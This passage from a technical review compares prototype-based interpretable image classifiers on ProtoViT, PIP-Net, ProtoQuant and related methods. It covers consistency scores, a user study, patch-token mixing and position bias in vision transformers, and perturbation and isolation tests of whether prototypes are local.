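| Prototypes per prediction | 2 | 20 | 504 | 6 |

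PIP-Net has perfect consistency and no target sensitivity. Its prototypes always match the same part, but they don't show which parts distinguish one class from another. A prototype can therefore be coherent without helping to explain the decision.

The two most accurate networks have the lowest explainability scores, even though the score includes accuracy. The published scores match the plain average of accuracy, independence from the background, completeness, correctness and target sensitivity. All four networks do well on the first two, so their overall scores differ less than the quality of their explanations does. The average of the last three is 0.40 for PIP-Net, 0.62 for ST-ProtoPNet, 0.78 for ProtoViT and 0.88 for ProtoFM.

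The consistency scores at both extremes may be partly due to how *Tell me why* calculates them. A prototype counts as matching a part if its share at any position inside that part, multiplied by its importance for the class, exceeds 0.1. A prototype that spreads over the whole bird would match the beak, wing and tail in every image, and would count as perfectly consistent. A prototype with an importance below 0.1 can't match any part. ProtoViT spreads its score over 504 prototypes, so many of them may fall below that threshold. Its stability of 0.98 would fit this explanation, since a prototype that matches no part both times counts as stable.

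*Tell me why* gives a different explanation for ProtoViT's zero, which is that its prototypes often move between different parts of the bird. Both explanations could be true. The result is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' user study, in which most participants ranked ProtoViT first for coherence.

These four networks differ in both method and backbone, so ProtoFM's lead could come from its frozen DINOv2 features, its method, or both.

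### What people could match

*DisParQ* also reports a study in which 120 people, recruited online, judged concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a concept dictionary built on CLIP-DINOiser. Each person answered 42 questions about bird, car and PartImageNet photographs, without knowing which method a concept came from. In half of the questions, they saw a concept's best-matching patches and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. In the other half, they saw a new image with four marked regions and chose the one that matched the concept, or none.

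The table shows how often they chose correctly, in per cent. Guessing would give 25 at most.

| Method | All | CUB | Stanford Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |

DisParQ did best overall on both tasks, but the results of the two tasks sometimes differed. On birds, participants rated its concepts as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but matched both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings but matched DisParQ's concepts 16 points more often than PIP-Net's. Consistency ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether people can predict where a concept will appear, and studies that collect only ratings may overstate or miss real differences between methods.

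PIP-Net probably used the same DINOv2 backbone here as in the other tests. If so, the gap between it and DisParQ comes from the method. CFM's lower scores could come from its method, its backbone or both.

*Tell me why* reports a smaller check of ProtoFM's prototypes on CUB. For each of 77 prototypes, the researchers drew 50 random cases in which the prototype contributed to a prediction and counted how many showed the most common feature. The average was 86 per cent, and 17 prototypes reached 100 per cent. Random cases are a harder test than the ten best matches used to measure purity. One prototype responded to people in the photographs, with 82 per cent agreement, and another to text such as a photographer's signature. Neither would count towards the consistency score on CUB, which covers only the 15 annotated bird parts, but the text prototype led the researchers to notice a possible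 bias in the dataset.

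## Whether a prototype responds to the image region it displays

Consistency and purity scores don't measure locality, so a prototype can do well on both even if its similarity comes from outside the region it displays.

### What a patch token contains

*SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that self-attention mixes the tokens in every layer, so the position of an influential output token doesn't show which part of the image its information came from.

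A transformer without registers reuses some patch tokens for global information, and these tokens lose most of the information about their original patch. Darcet and colleagues, who proposed registers in 2024, found that these tokens have unusually long vectors and tend to appear where a patch looks like its neighbours, as in a clear sky.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more backbones. For each backbone, they separated the 2 per cent of tokens with the longest vectors from the ordinary ones. They then trained linear models to recover either the patch's pixels or the class of the whole image from a single token.

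| Backbone | Pixel error, ordinary | Pixel error, longest | Class accuracy, ordinary (%) | Class accuracy, longest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 337 | 926 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, small | 383 | 522 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| DeiT3, medium | 801 | 1,506 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 573 | 984 | 59.2 | 69.5 |

In the giant DINOv2 model, the tokens with the largest norms hold much less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and more about the whole image. A prototype that matched one of them could display a patch of sky when it was responding to a bird elsewhere in the image.

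Ordinary tokens are a bigger concern for prototypes. A single ordinary token from the small DINOv2 is enough to identify the correct ImageNet class, out of 1,000, for more than half of the images. A random patch of 14 by 14 pixels could hardly be enough, so the token must contain information from other patches. Registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but they can't remove this kind of mixing, which occurs in the small DINOv2 even though that model shows none of the long-vector artefacts.

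DINOv2's tokens seem to keep more local detail than those of other backbones. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute its low pixel errors to a training loss that makes the network predict hidden patches. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that DINOv2's tokens match the content of their own patches better than tokens from CLIP or I-JEPA, another self-supervised backbone. In one CLIP example, a token responded to "cat" although the cat was in other patches.

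According to *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), most transformer classifiers use only the class token from the last layer, so their training loss never affects that layer's patch tokens, whereas DINOv2's training does. A prototype network that freezes a label-trained transformer may therefore be comparing vectors that were never trained to represent anything.

Still, a token can describe its own patch well and also contain information about the rest of the bird, so a good match between token and patch doesn't establish that the token represents only that patch.

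### Position in the features

A token can also encode where its patch lies in the image. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What DINO Saw*, using microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout, so a patch's content gives little clue to its position. They trained a linear model on about 2.5 per cent of the patches to predict horizontal and vertical position from the token, then tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in position that the model explained. A negative value is worse than always guessing the average position.

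| Backbone | Pretraining | Microscope images | Photographs of textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, base | images only | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2, base | images only | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| DINOv3, small plus | images only | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Masked autoencoder, base | images only | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| DeiT, base | ImageNet labels | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, base | images and text | 0.12 | 0.03 |

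In some channels of the small DINOv2, the values rise steadily across the image, almost regardless of what it shows. DINOv3 encodes position as rotations in every attention layer, partly to keep position out of the features, but it has the strongest position bias of all. Pawlowsky and colleagues can't yet explain why self-supervised training preserves so much position. The segmentation model SAM complicates the pattern, since it scored 0.77 after further training with labels.

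An exaggerated example shows how this could affect a prototype. Suppose a token has three numbers. The first two encode content, (1, 0) for a head and (0, 1) for a wing, and the third encodes position, 0.8 on the left and −0.8 on the right. A prototype taken from a head on the left is (1, 0, 0.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.22 with a head on the right and 0.39 with a wing on the left, so it would match the wing more closely even though it came from a head.

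The effect is probably much weaker on bird photographs, because Pawlowsky and colleagues found that position matters less relative to content in natural images. They also reduced the bias by fine-tuning DINOv2 with a different position encoding, which lowered its score on the microscope images from 0.86 to −0.06. The new model did about as well on standard segmentation tests, so a prototype network could probably use it without losing much performance.

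### Convolutional features also cover most of the image

Ma and colleagues argue that mixing is a problem for convolutional networks as well as transformers, because a cell in a deep convolutional network may also draw on the entire image.

However, convolutional networks and vision transformers may differ in how much distant pixels matter. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied the same concept-finding method to both. The concept maps marked object parts on convolutional networks but were diffuse on the transformer ViT-B/16. Removing the transformer's concepts also barely changed its predictions, but this is weak evidence because the classifier used a class token that still held information from the original image.

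### How the perturbation test works

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test whether a prototype's score depends only on the region it displays. For each CUB test image, they take the prototype with the highest similarity and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top ten per cent of its enlarged similarity map. They then change only the pixels outside this box, in up to 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

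Write $x$ for the original image and $\bar x$ for the altered one, $b$ for the box and $g$ for the prototype's highest similarity. Let $r$ be the number of prototypes from other classes with a higher similarity. Averaged over the test images, the measures are

$$\text{location change}=1-\mathbb E\,\frac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|},\qquad \text{activation change}=\mathbb E\,\frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)},$$

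$$\text{rank change}=\mathbb E\,[\,r(\bar x)-r(x)\,].$$

Accuracy change is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls. Lower is better for all four.

Suppose a box of 64 by 64 pixels moves 16 pixels to the right. The old and new boxes share 48 of the 80 columns they cover together, so their overlap is 0.6 and the location change is 40 per cent. If the similarity falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25 per cent. If three prototypes of other classes now score higher and none did before, the rank change is 3.

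Activation change is hard to compare between networks because it depends on the similarity formula. When the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 grows from 0.01 to 0.05, similarity under ProtoPNet's formula with $\epsilon = 0.01$ falls 27 per cent, from 3.92 to 2.86. Cosine similarity falls only 2 per cent, from 0.995 to 0.975. Location change largely avoids this problem because it depends on which positions score highest, not on the size of the scores.

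Location change has other weaknesses. If a similarity map is scattered, the rectangle around its peaks may cover most of the image and leave few pixels to alter. The test also can't detect a prototype that responds to position, because changing distant pixels doesn't move the patch. The search selects alterations that lower the score, not ones that move the rectangle, so a different alteration might move the rectangle further.

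### ProtoViT against convolutional networks

Ma and colleagues ran the test on ProtoViT with DeiT-Small and compared it with Sacha and colleagues' results for ResNet-34. The ProtoTree row in their comparison mistakenly repeats ProtoPNet's figures for everything except location change. The table below uses the figures from the original benchmark.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
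|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet, ResNet-34 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-34 | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoViT, DeiT-Small | 21.68 | 2.92 | 1.28 | 85.4 | 82.8 |

The correction lowers ProtoTree's activation change from 23.7 to 6.5 per cent but raises its accuracy loss from 8.2 to 12.1 points. ProtoViT still does better than ProtoTree on every measure.

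ProtoViT has the smallest changes in activation, rank and accuracy, but its displayed region moves more than TesNet's. ProtoViT beats ProtoPNet on location by only 2.3 points, with reported margins of 3.1 for ProtoViT and 1.7 for ProtoPNet. So the transformer compares well with these convolutional networks, but its prototypes are not clearly more local.

The test may also be lenient towards ProtoViT. ProtoViT displays at most four patches of 16 by 16 pixels per prototype, or about 2 per cent of the image, while the benchmark's box contains at least the top 10 per cent. If Ma and colleagues used that box, the test left a much larger area untouched than ProtoViT displays.

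The results for convolutional networks also depend heavily on the method and its training. Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's orthogonality and subspace losses and found that it stayed about as robust, so they attribute its robustness to its similarity function. That function could explain much of TesNet's low activation change, but it less easily explains the low location change.

They also trained the networks to be more local. They added an alignment loss that compares a prototype's similarity map on the full image with its map when everything outside the displayed region is hidden. They also covered random rectangles of half the training images with grey or noise. With both changes, ProtoPNet's location change fell from 24.0 to 8.5 per cent and its activation change from 23.7 to 1.7, without loss of accuracy. TesNet reached 9.0 and 0.1 with the random rectangles alone, while ProtoPool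 hardly improved.

Changing the convolutional backbone also affected the results. Without any special training, ProtoPNet had a location change of 17.9 per cent and an activation change of 7.0 on VGG-16, whose cells draw on a smaller area than ResNet-34's. Location change differed by 6.1 points between ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 and on VGG-16, but by only 2.3 points between ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 and ProtoViT. For activation change, the difference between the two backbones was somewhat smaller than the difference from ProtoViT. Since ProtoViT also differs from ProtoPNet in method, the comparison can't establish how much the transformer itself contributes.

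### What the class token costs

ProtoViT subtracts the class token from every patch token before matching. Ma and colleagues measured how this subtraction affects location. They also measured the effects of the coherence loss and the adjacency mask, which keeps the pieces of a prototype close together.

| Class token | Coherence loss | Adjacency mask | Accuracy (%) | Location change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
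| no | no | no | 84.32 | 31.02 |
| yes | no | no | 85.54 | 35.88 |
| yes | yes | no | 85.13 | 32.98 |
| yes | no | yes | 85.45 | 31.67 |
| no | yes | yes | 84.12 | 17.83 |
| yes | yes | yes | 85.37 | 21.68 |

With the mask and the coherence loss, using the class token raises accuracy from 84.12 to 85.37 per cent and location change from 17.83 to 21.68. With neither, it raises location change by about five points. Ma and colleagues expected this because the class token brings in information about the whole image. The ablated network was also trained without the class token, so subtracting the token may not be the only cause.

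The mask and the coherence loss reduce location change much more together than separately. Relative to the network with the class token, the coherence loss alone lowers it by 2.9 points and the mask alone by 4.2, but both together lower it by 14.2. Accuracy changes by less than half a point.

The tokens themselves may not have become more local. The mask limits where the pieces can go, which could keep the box in place even if each token still contained information from the whole bird. Activation change for each version would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation includes only accuracy and location change.

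### ProtoQuant and InfoDisent

ProtoQuant, with its codebook on a frozen backbone, permits a closer comparison because Janusz and colleagues tested it on both a convolutional network and a transformer. They also list InfoDisent, another prototype network for frozen backbones, in its transformer version. (They repeat the erroneous ProtoTree row as well.)

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
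|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.21 | 84.86 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 83.66 | 67.21 |

With the same method, the displayed region moves almost twice as much on the transformer as on the convolutional network, but the score hardly changes. Janusz and colleagues suggest that the transformer's global attention makes activations more stable. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because global attention also lets every altered pixel affect every token. ProtoViT's activation change on a DeiT-Small backbone was 2.92 per cent, so the architecture alone doesn't produce a value of 0.07.

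Alternatively, many positions on the transformer may match a code about equally well. If one position weakened, the highest score would barely fall, but the box could jump to another position. This would fit the scattered maps that Xue and colleagues found, and it would mean that the displayed region is only one of several that could have produced the score.

ProtoQuant's softmax may also hide changes in cosine similarity. The paper's formula multiplies each cosine by a temperature of 0.1, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower a code's share by only about 2 per cent if the other codes' cosines stayed the same. But the paper also describes small temperatures as sharpening the competition between codes, which would require dividing by 0.1. The same drop could then lower a small share by about 86 per cent. The activation change can't be interpreted with confidence until it is clear which version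 produced it.

Janusz and colleagues blame the high location change on inaccurate methods for displaying prototypes. They don't test this, and it would have to explain why the change is much lower on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

The ProtoQuant paper attributes the small loss of accuracy under attack to the frozen backbone's ability to ignore background noise, with help from the codebook. A simpler explanation is that the attack targets a single code, while ProtoQuant spreads the evidence for a class over many codes, so weakening one should have little effect.

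InfoDisent shows why measuring location change alone isn't enough. Its displayed region barely moves, and its strongest prototype loses only 0.11 per cent of its activation. Yet on average nearly 14 more prototypes from other classes overtake that prototype, and accuracy falls by 16.45 points. The prediction therefore depends heavily on pixels outside the prototype's box, even though the displayed prototype may be local. Janusz and colleagues suspect that InfoDisent's method of separating information into channels keeps the location stable, but they don't explain the fall in accuracy.

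### A fair test for self-supervised backbones

None of the backbones named in these comparisons is self-supervised. A fair test would keep the method and the amount of tuning fixed and change only the backbone, using a convolutional network, a label-trained transformer and a self-supervised transformer of similar size. It would alter everything outside the displayed patches and, in a separate run, remove those patches. If a prototype's score is local, it should change little in the first run and drop in the second. The test would also need to cover every prototype that contributes to the prediction, and measure changes relative to the predicted class's lead, so that the similarity formula doesn't determine the result.

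No published test seems to do all of this. The closest is an audit of transformer-based networks in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026). It encodes each displayed region alone, deleting all other patch tokens before the first layer, then measures the accuracy that remains. It also retrains the last layers under this restriction, since a network may fail simply because it has never processed such short inputs.

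In a second test they alter the pixels. Let $e_n(x)$ be the evidence that the network assigns to region $n$, $x_n$ the image with all other regions removed, and $x_{-n}$ the image with only region $n$ removed. The two measures are

$$\text{outside influence}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_n)-e_n(x)|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|},\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|}.$$

If a wing prototype contributes 4 points in the full image and 3 when only the wing is visible, the outside influence is 25 per cent. If it still contributes 3.2 points when the wing is painted over, the retained evidence is 80 per cent. The table gives the results on CUB as percentages, with removed pixels replaced by the average image colour.

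| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | Isolated | Isolated, retrained | Outside influence | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | labels | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | labels | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | labels | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | no labels | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | no labels | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |

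The networks on self-supervised backbones lose less accuracy in isolation and recover much more of it with retraining, but they also use larger transformers and different methods. ProtoViT's accuracy collapses partly because its regions are small. It reached 44.8 per cent when Tomczyk and colleagues replaced them with their own discovered parts.

Zhu and colleagues' network does no better than the label-trained ones on retained evidence. Its consistency score in the same study was 63.0 per cent, so its prototypes return to the same part fairly reliably. Yet most of their evidence remains when that part is removed. ProtoPFormer retains as much evidence as ProtoPNet on the same backbone, which supports the suspicion that its compact maps hide the mixing.

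Retained evidence can overstate the mixing, because a similarity score may be well above zero even for a blank patch. A comparison within Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, IsoPartFormer, avoids this problem. IsoPartFormer uses a giant DINOv2 with registers and encodes each part separately, apart from explicit terms for pairs of parts. With full attention, the network retained 86.0 per cent of a part's evidence after the part was removed, compared with 5.9 per cent when parts were isolated. Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, from 92.6 to 91.9 per cent.

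Their ablation also suggests that fine-tuning the backbone for accuracy, rather than freezing it, makes the part tokens depend more on the rest of the image. With full attention, outside influence rose from 8.2 per cent with the frozen DINOv2 to 20.4 per cent after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it fell from 0.53 to 0.31. The audit includes no convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether even the frozen DINOv2 is more local than a ResNet.
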